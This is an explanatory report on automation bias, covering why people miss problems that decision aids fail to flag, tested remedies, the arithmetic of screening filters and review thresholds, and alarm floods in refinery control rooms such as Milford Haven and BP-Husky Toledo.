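A reader of mammograms might have good reason to do this. Suppose a clinic can recall 50 out of every 1,000 women for further tests, and the software's marks lead a reader to recall ten women they would otherwise have sent home. To stay within the limit, the reader has to recall ten fewer of the others, most obviously those with a faintly suspicious feature that the software left unmarked. The reader may now find more cancers overall, but will miss some they would have caught without the software. A raised threshold could also explain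 the general caution of the aided readers in the mammography experiment.

False prompts can also cause misses by taking up people's time. Radiologists are known to try to explain every mark, even when they suspect it is spurious. This leaves them less time to search the rest of the image, so they may miss an unmarked cancer. A more sensitive aid usually produces more false prompts, so it could make this problem worse, although it would also leave fewer cancers unmarked.

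If an aid flags nearly all real problems, people can also learn, correctly, that an unflagged case is less likely to contain one, and a sensible person will spend less time on it. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance", meaning it follows from sound reasoning about the evidence. It still produces an omission error when the aid misses a problem that only a full search would have found.

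Distrust does not reliably prevent errors of omission. People sometimes put in less effort when they share a task with others, which psychologists call social loafing, and the mere presence of an automated aid may have a similar effect. People may also fall back on an aid they distrust when a case is very uncertain and they have nothing better to consult. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of this among readers looking for hard-to-detect cancers. Warning staff not to trust the software might therefore fail to reduce omissions, because they may already distrust it.

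The diagram shows plausible causes drawn from earlier research and the team's work in breast screening. It does not estimate how much each cause contributes, which probably varies between workplaces and even between cases. For instance, an experienced reader might depend on the software for one kind of abnormality but ignore it for another.

### Why a sensible remedy may not reduce errors

Alberdi and colleagues give the example of requiring people to record a provisional decision before they see the aid's output. This rule seems well suited to preventing omission errors, because a reader who doesn't yet know which areas the software has marked has to search the whole image.

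Suppose that software fails to mark 100 cancers, and that readers catch 50 of them without the software but only 30 with it. Suppose also that five of the 20 extra misses happen because readers stop searching, and 15 because they see a suspicious feature but won't act on it unless the software marks it. The new rule, which has readers record a provisional decision before they see the software's marks, can prevent at most the first five. In the other 15 cases, readers still see the feature, but they record "no recall" and leave that decision unchanged when the software doesn't mark it.

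Even those five are uncertain. A reader who now searches the whole image may find the feature but dismiss it because it has no mark, so the cancer still goes undetected. Recording decisions also takes time. If readers have to finish the same number of images in a shift, they may hurry through the later ones and miss five cancers they would have caught before. The total would then still be 30, but a supervisor who checked only whether readers searched every image would conclude the rule was working.

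## Accountability, training with failures and task sharing as remedies

If people overlook problems because they check less when an aid is silent, an employer can try to make them check more. Researchers have told people they were accountable for their work, warned them about automation bias, given them a partner, let them practise with an aid that fails, and temporarily returned the automated task to them. Some of these remedies reduced commission errors without measurably reducing omission errors, so a single figure for both kinds of error can be misleading.

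People can question a wrong alert when it appears, but nothing prompts them to look for a problem the aid has missed, so they will catch it only if they were already looking. A remedy for omission errors therefore has to change what people do during the long stretches when the aid reports nothing.

### Answering for one's performance

In the flight experiment that Skitka described for NASA, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44). They reported this feeling after the flights, so they may have been describing how much they had relied on the aid. But if shedding responsibility does cause omissions, giving it back to operators should prevent some of them.

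In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduced automation-related errors among 181 participants. Some participants were accountable for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their responses, their speed or their tracking of the target. Only those accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer of these errors.

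People who expect to justify their accuracy also learn that accuracy is the goal, and a clear goal can make people try harder even if nobody will question them. This rival explanation fits the results for participants who were accountable for speed or tracking, since those goals gave them no extra reason to watch for unannounced events. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need another group of people who were told to aim for accuracy but knew they would never have to explain themselves.

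On either explanation, it matters what people are held accountable for. A hospital knows the same day how many mammograms each reader has finished, but it may not learn for years that a reader missed a cancer. Managers can therefore easily end up holding staff accountable for speed, and doing so did not reduce errors in the experiment.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, the 1998 simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were for their performance and found no significant effect. The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues and less likely to make errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), an earlier summary by Mosier,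 Skitka and colleagues, reported the same association among students and commercial pilots.

That association does not show that an airline could reduce errors by making its pilots feel more accountable. A careful pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments without either causing the other. The researchers also made the comparison only after the planned one had found nothing, which makes a chance result more likely.

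The students and pilots may have differed because the students had little at stake, so having to justify their performance was a real change for them. Airline pilots already know that their passengers' lives and their own depend on the flight, and an experimenter's demand may add little to that. If so, accountability would help most where people feel that nobody cares how well they check, but these studies did not test that directly. Wilkins noted in a thesis that most accountability research has looked at how people deal with one another, and that surprisingly little concerns people working with automation.

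### Warnings about bias and reminders to verify

Telling people about the problem takes less effort than interviewing them about their performance. Skitka's second experiment for NASA tested this approach with 144 students, who flew four simulated flights as 48 individuals and 48 pairs. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

The crews received one of three kinds of training. In the first, they learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and in the second, they learned that they had to. In the third, they learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, including by watching the instruments even when the aid gave no prompt. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction from the aid.

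Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%), and none of these measures significantly changed that figure. Training about bias did reduce commission errors. Crews who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told they must verify and 3.84 for those told they could.

Two of the measures were unlikely to reduce omissions. The "Verify" prompt appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so it was absent whenever the aid missed an event. The order to verify also covered only the aid's instructions, so a crew could have obeyed it fully and still ignored the gauges the rest of the time.

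The training about bias did cover omissions, so its failure is more informative, but the experiment may have been too small to show a moderate benefit. This training cut commission errors by about a third, and the same proportional cut in omissions would have been about 0.6 of an event per crew. With 32 crews receiving each kind of training and a standard deviation of 1.81 omissions, two groups would often differ by about half an event by chance. The results therefore make a large effect on omissions unlikely, but the training could still have cut them by about a third.

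There is still good reason to expect training to have a smaller effect on omissions. When an instruction appears, a student who remembers the training can check it against one gauge in a second or two. To prevent omissions, the student has to keep the training in mind continuously while steering with a joystick, and will find nothing wrong on almost every check of the gauges. Employers who evaluate a course on automation bias by planting false alerts could therefore measure a real improvement without learning anything about the problems staff overlook.

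### A second person

The experiment found no significant difference between 48 pairs and 48 individuals in how often they missed events that the aid did not announce. In their published account, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that teams and individuals were equally likely to miss these events. If two people watched independently and each missed 31% of the unannounced events, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Pairs would then miss an average of about 0.6 of the six events instead of 1.85, and the experiment would very probably have detected so large a difference.

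The members of each pair were not watching independently, because both used the same aid and both were reassured when it gave no alert. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The pilot pressed all the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a gauge in the red zone had to tell the pilot. The count of missed events doesn't show whether the co-pilot saw nothing or assumed that the pilot was handling it.

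Social loafing may also have contributed. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched for brief flashes on a computer screen. Those working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as they did alone.

Mosier and others ran a companion study at NASA Ames, published in 2001, with professional pilots in two-person crews. According to Skitka, automation bias persisted in these crews. But the study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it shows only that a second pilot does not eliminate the bias.

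A second check could still help if the second person works separately and without the aid, so that they don't share the first person's reasons for not looking. This would take more work than seating two people in front of the same display, because the second person would have to do the whole search. Both people might still miss problems that are hard for everyone to find.

### Practising with an aid that fails

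People tend to check less because checking rarely finds anything. Training can counter this by letting them experience failures before they face a real one. Researchers in Berlin tested this with AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system.

Five automatic subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within set limits. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, and an aid sounds an alarm, displays a diagnosis and lists the repair steps. The operator can check the aid at any time by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows or a graph of the past four minutes. Each reading disappears after ten seconds, so the researchers can count how often an operator looks and at what. Meanwhile, the operator must record one reading every minute and respond quickly whenever a symbol appears.

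The design separates checking the readings while the aid reports no fault, which guards against a missed alarm, from checking them after an alarm, which tests whether the diagnosis is right.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to find and manage faults by hand and then, on another day, with a diagnostic aid. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid worked correctly on all ten practice faults. For the other half, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter told these students after each practice run how well they had detected the faults. The results exclude one student who did not follow the fault-finding procedure.

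Everyone then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warned that the aid could fail | Warned, and practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
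| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

Of the remedies tested on operators, practice with failures produced the clearest reduction in omission errors, and the reduction was large. Both groups had received the warning, so the difference came from the practice. But the percentages correspond to only about 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The group that had only received a warning improved sharply by the second unannounced fault. They may have realised that the aid had missed the first one when the cabin's readings went far out of range. If so, one real miss helped them about as much as two misses in training had helped the others. But the training came before the first real miss, which matters a great deal if that miss could kill someone. Training would matter even more in work where people never find out about their omissions, because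 they could not learn from them as these students apparently did within the hour.

More frequent checking may not explain the result. Students who caught the first unannounced fault had not checked significantly more often beforehand than those who overlooked it. With so few students, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. But practice might also have changed what students noticed when they looked.

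The training did not reduce commission errors. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, and 74% of all the students carried out the wrong repair at the end. But in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses later verified diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. In an exploratory analysis, they did not look at the system any more often while the aid reported no fault.

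Students in these experiments evidently learned which part of the aid to distrust and continued to rely on the rest. That is sensible if the failures in training reflect how the real product fails, but otherwise the training may protect against the wrong error. Suppose a hospital teaches doctors about its prescribing software by showing them false alerts. On this evidence, the doctors would learn to question alerts but would still trust the software when no alert appeared. To reduce omissions, the hospital would have to include dangerous prescriptions that the software let through, and tell the doctors afterwards which ones they had missed.

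After detecting a fault, operators must also diagnose and manage it. *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* describes another process-control simulation, in which participants handled several routine faults with an aid that failed just as a new fault occurred. Their diagnosis and management of that fault were significantly impaired. Practice with missed alarms should therefore probably include fixing the problem without help.

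Bahner and colleagues tested their students straight after training. The gap in checking did not shrink significantly over the nine faults that the aid announced correctly, which is somewhat reassuring, but the students worked through those faults in little more than an hour. In training, the aid missed two of ten faults. Someone who then uses a product that misses one in 1,000 will gradually discover that it is much more reliable than the training implied, and will have good reason to check less. An employer could repeat the training, but would have to keep showing staff failures far more often than they really happen.

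### Returning the task to the operator

Adaptive task allocation moves a task between the automation and the person during the work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used it to interrupt a long period of automated monitoring. Participants did much the same work as in the 1993 experiments, over three half-hour sessions, and had to catch any engine problems the automation missed.

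In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the automation. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took it over. The engine task stayed automated throughout for the control groups.

All groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before, even though the automation was doing the task again. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the improvement would have lasted a full shift.

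A later experiment did not find a lasting benefit from shorter turns. In *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Jones, 2007), 54 students flew four 25-minute sessions with automation that was 30%, 60% or 90% reliable. Half of them repeatedly took manual control for five minutes after about 20 minutes of automation. These students detected more malfunctions and responded faster during the manual periods, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed.

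Five minutes of manual work may be too short to change how people monitor afterwards. Jones's experiment also had only nine students for each combination of group and reliability, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Better detection during the manual periods is a weak result, though, because people were then doing the task themselves. If that is the only gain, an organisation gets better monitoring for five minutes in every 25 and has to do without the automation during those minutes.

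Skitka's students handled ordinary events better with the aid than without it. So even when the benefit of manual periods carries over, people will mishandle some problems during those periods that the automation would have caught. Manual periods might still be worthwhile with an aid that fails often, but with one that hardly ever fails, frequent manual periods could easily cause more misses than they prevent.

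It is also hard to decide when these periods should occur. Switching only when someone's monitoring deteriorates seems more efficient than a fixed schedule, but it requires knowing how many failures that person has missed. Parasuraman and colleagues knew this because they had programmed the failures, but an employer usually doesn't unless it plants test cases. Johnson, reviewing work on adaptive automation, adds that switching triggered by performance sometimes made people feel more overloaded and tired. Under high stress, people who could choose when to switch used more active strategies and felt more confident than those whose system switched automatically. But someone who has stopped checking because everything seems fine may see no reason to take the task back.

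Variable-priority training is meant to improve how people divide their attention without switching the automation off. Trainees do all their tasks at once, while the instructor changes which one they should emphasise. A trainee pilot might concentrate on steering for ten minutes, then on the engine gauges, then on fuel. Trainees practise shifting attention deliberately and learn how much they can take from one task before it suffers. This could plausibly help an operator who neglects the gauges because steering is more demanding, but it is less useful for a radiologist who notices a faint shadow and dismisses it.

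### When the case never reaches the person

In all these experiments, people could still check the raw information. The students could have looked at the gauge, and the AutoCAMS operators could have clicked on the tank level. A screening filter removes that option. Suppose an insurer's software pays most claims automatically and sends only the suspicious ones to an investigator. If the software clears a fraudulent claim, the investigator won't see it, however strongly they feel accountable for catching fraud. A second investigator working from the same queue won't see it either.

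Practice with the software's failures could teach the investigator that it misses a certain kind of fraud, such as a series of small claims from one address. Knowing this does not return paid claims for review, but it could help if the investigator can search those claims or persuade the company to change the filter. The remedy then includes a change to the investigator's access or to the filter, as well as training. Without such access, the investigator can check more thoroughly only the claims that the software flags. More thorough checking may also slow the work, and the company might respond by sending the investigator fewer claims.

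Returning the task to the person could recover some cases, depending on what is returned. If the insurer switches the filter off for an hour and the investigator reads every claim that arrives, the investigator may catch frauds that the software would have cleared, because the filter is no longer withholding them. The investigator still does not see the claims that the filter clears during the rest of the day. An hour of full review therefore resembles an audit sample, except that the claims arriving in that hour may not be typical of the rest.

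Accountability could also help if it applied to the people who choose the filter and its threshold. They can change which claims an investigator sees, but they would need to know how many frauds the filter clears. A manager judged only by how many frauds investigators confirm and how many hours they spend would have little reason to find out.

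## The arithmetic of putting a filter before a person

An organisation that uses software to help its staff find problems can let them see every case or only the flagged ones. It can also do without the software. To compare how many real problems staff would catch under each arrangement, it needs four rates:

- s is the software's sensitivity, the share of real problems it flags.
- h is the share of problems that people detect without the software.
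- h1 is the share of flagged problems that people detect.
- h0 is the share of unflagged problems that people detect when they can still see them.

With an advisory aid, people can catch a problem in two ways. Either the software flags it and they respond correctly, which has a probability of s × h1, or the software misses it and they find it themselves, which has a probability of (1 − s) × h0. Adding the two gives

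detection with an advisory aid = s × h1 + (1 − s) × h0.

A screening filter removes the second possibility, which leaves

detection with a screening filter = s × h1.

The difference, (1 − s) × h0, is what people's remaining vigilance contributes. If h0 falls to zero, an organisation could truthfully say that a person reviews every case, but it would catch only the problems it would have caught if the software had withheld the unflagged cases.

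Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, wrote the first formula in terms of failures instead of detections. They pointed out that improving the software can reduce failures only so much, because people will still mishandle some of the problems it flags. Even with perfect software, detection cannot exceed h1.

### Break-even sensitivity in the prescribing experiment

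Lyell and colleagues measured all three human rates in medical students who were prescribing medicines. The students caught 50.9% of unsafe medicines without alerts (h), 91.7% of those the software flagged (h1) and 22.2% of those it missed (h0). The table applies the formulas to software of different sensitivities.

| Sensitivity of the software | Detection with an advisory aid | Detection with a screening filter |
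|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| 50% | 57.0% | 45.9% |
| 70% | 70.9% | 64.2% |
| 90% | 84.8% | 82.5% |
| 99% | 91.0% | 90.8% |

The software is worth having, on detection alone, when these figures exceed the 50.9% that students caught without it. Setting each formula equal to h gives the break-even sensitivity:

advisory aid: s = (h − h0) / (h1 − h0) = 0.41

screening filter: s = h / h1 = 0.56

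Software that flags half of the unsafe medicines would therefore help these students as an advisory aid but harm their performance as a filter.

At 90% sensitivity, the choice between the two arrangements makes little difference. Out of 1,000 unsafe medicines, the software would miss 100. Students working without alerts would have caught about 51 of those, but students with a silent aid would catch only 22. Most of these catches are lost because students search less well when the aid is silent, and withholding the cases loses the remaining 22.

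A filter could make up for this loss if people used the time it saved to examine flagged cases more carefully. At 90% sensitivity, students would have to catch 94.2% of flagged problems instead of 91.7%. That seems achievable, but no student in the experiment worked behind a filter, so the filter column depends on h1 staying the same. The advisory column is also uncertain, because the false alerts that accompanied the software's misses may have lowered the 22.2%.

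An organisation can also have other staff look for problems among the cleared cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, a 2026 simulation of food-benefit payments in the United States, compared reviewing only the cases that AI flagged with a combined approach that kept ordinary review for the rest. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors and reviewers corrected 80% of those, the AI-only approach reached the payment-error target in 17 jurisdictions and the combined approach in 25. Swapping the two percentages gave 17 and 24. The AI-only result stayed the same because 0.6 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.6 both give 48% in the filter formula. The combined approach did slightly worse after the swap because reviewers left more errors uncorrected in the flagged cases, which got no second review.

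### When people and software miss the same cases

In the prescribing experiment, the medicines the software missed were no harder to spot than those it flagged. But real software often fails on cases that people also find hard, so average rates can be misleading.

Strigini and colleagues illustrated this with invented but realistic figures for breast screening. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 cancers are easy to detect and 100 are difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones, or 104 in all. Readers catch 82% of the easy cancers that the software misses but only 10% of the difficult ones, so they recover about 56 of the 104. Applying the readers' average rate across all 1,000 cancers, about 75%, would give an estimate of 78.

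The same overlap makes a filter less harmful, because some of the cancers it withholds are ones that readers would have missed anyway.

The example also shows that designers should improve an advisory aid and a filter in different ways. Strigini and colleagues calculated the effect of cutting the software's misses tenfold, either for easy cancers or for difficult ones. The filter column below extends their calculation, assuming that readers respond to flagged cancers in the same way.

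| Cancers missed per 1,000 | Advisory aid | Screening filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | 189 | 245 |
| Ten times fewer misses among easy cancers | 187 | 196 |
| Ten times fewer misses among difficult cancers | 171 | 223 |

Improving an advisory aid on easy cancers prevents almost no misses, because readers find most of them without its help. When a filter withholds easy cancers, readers never see them and so miss ones they would mostly have found. Improving a filter on easy cancers therefore prevents more misses than improving it on difficult ones. A developer who improves an advisory aid on difficult cancers and then sells it as a filter may have worked on the wrong cases.

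### When better software changes how people work

The formulas can predict the effect of a small change to the software, but people may behave differently after a larger one. Readers might become less attentive as the software improves, which would lower h0. Strigini and colleagues thought this might not happen in breast screening, where cancers and the software's misses are both so rare that readers may not notice an improvement.

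When software is sensitive, a fall in h0 matters less than a fall in h1. If the developers of the prescribing software raised its sensitivity from 90% to 95%, overall detection would rise from 84.8% to 87.1% even if students then caught no unflagged problems (h0 = 0). But if the developers did this by lowering the alert threshold, students would also get more false alerts and might start to dismiss correct ones. Even with h0 unchanged, the gain would disappear if h1 fell from 91.7% to about 88%.

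### The price that a threshold implies

An organisation can set its threshold by the pharmacist's rule for when a review is worthwhile, allowing for the fact that reviewers don't catch every problem. Suppose that a review costs c, that catching a problem saves L, and that a particular case has probability p of containing a problem. The reviewer catches a flagged problem with probability h1, so the case is worth reviewing if

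p × h1 × L ≥ c.

Rearranging this shows what value an organisation places on catching a problem when it sets its threshold at p:

L = c / (p × h1).

The organisation may never have discussed this price, but it acts as if catching a problem were worth that much. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for checking text that software has read from financial documents. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field, because fields differ in how much an error costs and how well reviewers catch it.

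Suppose a port receives 100,000 food consignments a year, of which 100 are contaminated. An inspection costs £50 and detects contamination 90% of the time. Software sorts the consignments into four bands by risk.

| Risk band | Consignments | Contaminated | Inspection cost per contaminated consignment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 500 | 50 | £556 |
| High | 1,500 | 25 | £3,333 |
| Medium | 8,000 | 15 | £29,630 |
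| Low | 90,000 | 10 | £500,000 |

If finding a contaminated consignment saves £100,000, the port should inspect the first three bands. The filter's sensitivity is then 90%, and inspectors find 81 of the 100 contaminated consignments. The port accepts that ten others will pass uninspected, because finding one of them would cost £500,000.

Because 9,910 of the 10,000 inspected consignments are clean, inspectors may start to search less carefully. If they caught only 60% of the contamination in the medium band, each find there would cost £44,444. Inspection would still be worthwhile, but less clearly so.

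The share of cases that a person should see can vary widely with these costs. In a simulation, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) lowered the cost of a review from the full cost of a miss to a five-hundredth of it, and the share of cases its method sent to a person rose from 1.7% to 44.0%. The reviewer's skill also mattered. The software alone was 92.7% accurate, but accuracy fell to 84.2% with a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, even though the method took that weakness into account.

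### When staffing sets the threshold

Many organisations, like the complaints office, set the threshold by how many cases staff have time to review rather than by calculating it from costs. If the port has enough inspectors for 2,000 consignments a year, they will inspect only the two highest bands, and the filter's sensitivity will be 75% instead of 90%. Inspecting the medium band as well would cost £400,000 and prevent £1.35 million of harm, but the port may never make that comparison if it sets staffing separately.

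If the number of consignments in every band then rises by half and the port hires no more inspectors, they will reach all of the highest band but only slightly more than half of the high band. Without any change to the software, the filter's sensitivity will drop to about 64%.

*Queue & AI* (2026) models this effect for people who check AI-generated work. Time spent on one item delays the others in the queue, so reviewers check fewer items when the queue is long. They check more when errors do more harm or when review catches more of them. An organisation may therefore accept a risk on a busy day that it would have paid someone to check on a quiet one.

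*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) calculates the best thresholds for a fixed number of human reviews. Managers can repeat the calculation with different numbers to see how much performance would improve if the organisation could afford more reviews.

The shortfall can be large in computer security. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67% of them. If a tool flagged 95% of attacks and analysts picked 33% of its alerts at random, they would examine about 31% of the attacks. Analysts presumably choose better than randomly, but the tool's advertised sensitivity would still overstate the share of attacks that anyone examines.

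### The best threshold for a person and an alarm together

Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to best balance its own detections against false alarms. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) argued that this does not get the best performance from the alarm and its operator together. They used signal detection theory to model both as detectors that receive imperfect, partly shared information and respond when the evidence passes a threshold. Changing the alarm's threshold affects how the operator monitors, so Sorkin and Woods recommended considering the operator's workload when setting it.

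Wickens and Colcombe (2007) write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that Sorkin and Woods showed that an operator with an alarm may do better than the operator alone only if false alarms are fairly rare. Lowering the alarm's threshold raises s, but the extra false alarms can lower h1 enough to more than cancel the benefit.

Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments gave a more favourable result for low thresholds. Student pilots carried out a steering task while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, an on-off alert made ten misses and ten false alarms over 80 aircraft, and in the other it made four misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they identified conflicts more accurately and steered better. But more than half of the aircraft in these experiments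 were on a collision course, so even the second alert was right most of the time. At the port, where only one flagged consignment in 111 is contaminated, a lower threshold could reduce people's willingness to respond much more.

An ideal operator would also require stronger evidence of a problem when a useful aid has not flagged a case. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated how much stronger in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. In one example, the aid and the operator are equally good at telling problems from harmless cases, a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, and half of the cases are problems. The operator would detect 88% of problems without the aid. With it, the operator would detect 97% of flagged problems and 57% of unflagged ones. Overall detection would stay at 88%, but the operator would wrongly treat 45% of harmless cases as problems,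 down from 58% without the aid.

The break-even sensitivities above count only detections. As the example shows, an aid that catches no additional problems may still be worth having if it saves people from acting on false alarms.

*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people shift their cut-off in the direction the aid indicates, but often by less than they should. This seems to conflict with experiments in which people rely too heavily on an aid's silence. The difference may depend on how much attention the task demands. Meyer and Kuchar cite an experiment in which people listened for a faint sound with a visual cue to help them. Participants generally gave the cue too little weight, but when it was highly accurate they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound was still the better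 guide. People may give an aid too little weight when they have already seen all the evidence, but may treat it as a reason to stop looking when they still have to search.

### Do aids stop helping below 70% reliability?

In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon tried to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They defined reliability as the share of all cases, with or without a problem, that the aid classifies correctly. They gathered 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it. A line fitted to these scores crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

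Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They removed studies without a suitable unaided comparison, added three others and measured the size of each effect instead of only its significance. They estimated the crossover point at 65%, with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and they could not have estimated a crossover point without these two, which came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

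Meyer and Kuchar's analysis gives a theoretical reason to doubt a fixed cut-off, because an aid's value depends on how good people are without it. By their calculations, an aid helps most when it is about as good as the person at telling problems from harmless cases. A much weaker aid adds almost nothing even if the person uses it perfectly, and it can make performance worse if the person trusts it too much. Most participants in the studies that Rein and colleagues analysed were not experts, so an aid that helped them might still hinder an experienced air traffic controller. The same applies to filters. If the prescribing students had caught 80% of unsafe medicines unaided instead of 50.9%, with h1 unchanged, a filter would have needed a sensitivity of 87% to break even.

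Reliability is also a poor measure when problems are rare. Software that never flagged a consignment at the port would classify 99.9% of them correctly, while the filter that flags 90 of the 100 contaminated ones would classify only 90.1% correctly. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with the conflict-prediction tool. Its best reliability in one set of tests was 96.4%, far above the 70% cut-off, if they counted the absence of an alert as correct for aircraft that never came into conflict, including some that were more than 20 nautical miles apart. If they left out all correct non-alerts, its best score was 19.2%, far below the cut-off.

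Both analyses included only studies in which people could still see all the information without the aid, so neither estimates how reliable a screening filter needs to be. To work that out, an organisation would have to measure how many problems its own staff catch unaided and how many they catch when the software flags them, then use an audit sample to estimate how many the filter misses.

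## Alarm suppression in industrial control rooms

In a refinery or power station, the control system raises an alarm when a sensor reading crosses a set limit. On a normal day this produces only a few alarms an hour. During an upset, one fault can disturb many readings at once and produce more alarms than anyone can read. Engineers use alarm suppression to remove the less useful alarms so that operators notice the rest, but suppression can also remove an alarm that operators need.

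### Too many alarms to read

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes what followed. Staff kept one unit running while liquid hydrocarbon flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. When the vessel filled, the liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system into a flare line that could not handle it. A pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

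HSE's investigators found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. The operators needed to realise that liquid was entering a vessel and not leaving it. Their screens gave no overview of the process, so they would have had to work this out from individual readings and alarms.

Operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, faced much the same problem on 20 September 2022. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), reconstructs the evening. Naphtha is a flammable liquid that refineries distil from crude oil.

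| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:41 pm | An operator opens a valve that sends naphtha to a tower whose outlet is closed |
| 5:53 pm | Two high-level alarms for the tower sound |
| 6:06 pm | An operator temporarily suppresses both alarms |
| 6:09 pm | Naphtha from the tower reaches a drum meant for fuel gas |
| 6:10 pm | High-level alarms for the drum sound |
| 6:16 pm | An operator radios colleagues outside to check the drum |
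| 6:30 pm | A gas detector near the drum passes its alarm limit, but its control-room alarm is disabled |
| 6:32 pm | Two workers begin releasing naphtha from the drum onto the ground |
| 6:46 pm | The vapour ignites and fatally injures both workers |
| 7:04 pm | An operator closes the valve that has been feeding the tower |

The control console had received 3,712 alarms in 12 hours. Under industry guidance, one person can handle at most about ten alarms in ten minutes, and anything above that is an alarm flood. The drum's high-level alarm had a high priority and the matching colour, but 55 alarms arrived between 6:10 and 6:17.

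The operators had the drum drained but did not stop the flow into it. The most frequent alarm during that period, for high flow from the gas plant to the drum, pointed towards the source. It sounded 22 times in one minute, and the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

Suppressing the tower's two alarms may not have changed the outcome, since the operators had 13 minutes to act on them beforehand and the drum's own alarms still sounded. But the tower's alarms disappeared from the active list three minutes before naphtha reached the drum, so they were missing when they could have helped the operators work out where it was coming from.

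The refinery's monthly figures gave little sign of this danger. In most months of 2022, the BP-Husky console was within the targets set by the International Society of Automation (ISA). ISA's alarm-management standard, ISA-18.2, recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. One per cent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet the target even if one operator spent nearly a whole shift in flood.

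The CSB therefore recommended that ISA add targets for individual floods, including their duration and peak alarm rate. ISA agreed and supplied a plan and timetable. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), the board classed this response as acceptable on 13 May 2025 and left the recommendation open. According to another CSB *Status Change Summary*, the refinery's new owner has already begun measuring floods daily as well as monthly and reviewing each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

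### How a reading becomes an alarm

Suppose a pump normally delivers cooling water at a pressure of 8 bar, and the plant wants an alarm if the pressure gets too low. The control system might process each reading as follows:

1. A sensor measures the pressure at the pump's outlet.
2. The system compares the reading with a limit of 5 bar.
3. If the reading is below 5 bar, the system waits five seconds before it activates the alarm. This on-delay prevents alarms for brief dips.
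4. Once the alarm is active, it clears only when the pressure rises above 5.5 bar. The half-bar gap is the deadband, which prevents a pressure hovering around 5 bar from setting off the alarm again and again.
5. The system looks up the alarm's priority, which engineers have chosen in advance according to how serious the problem is and how quickly someone must act.
6. Unless a suppression setting applies, the alarm appears on the operator's list with a colour and sound that indicate its priority.

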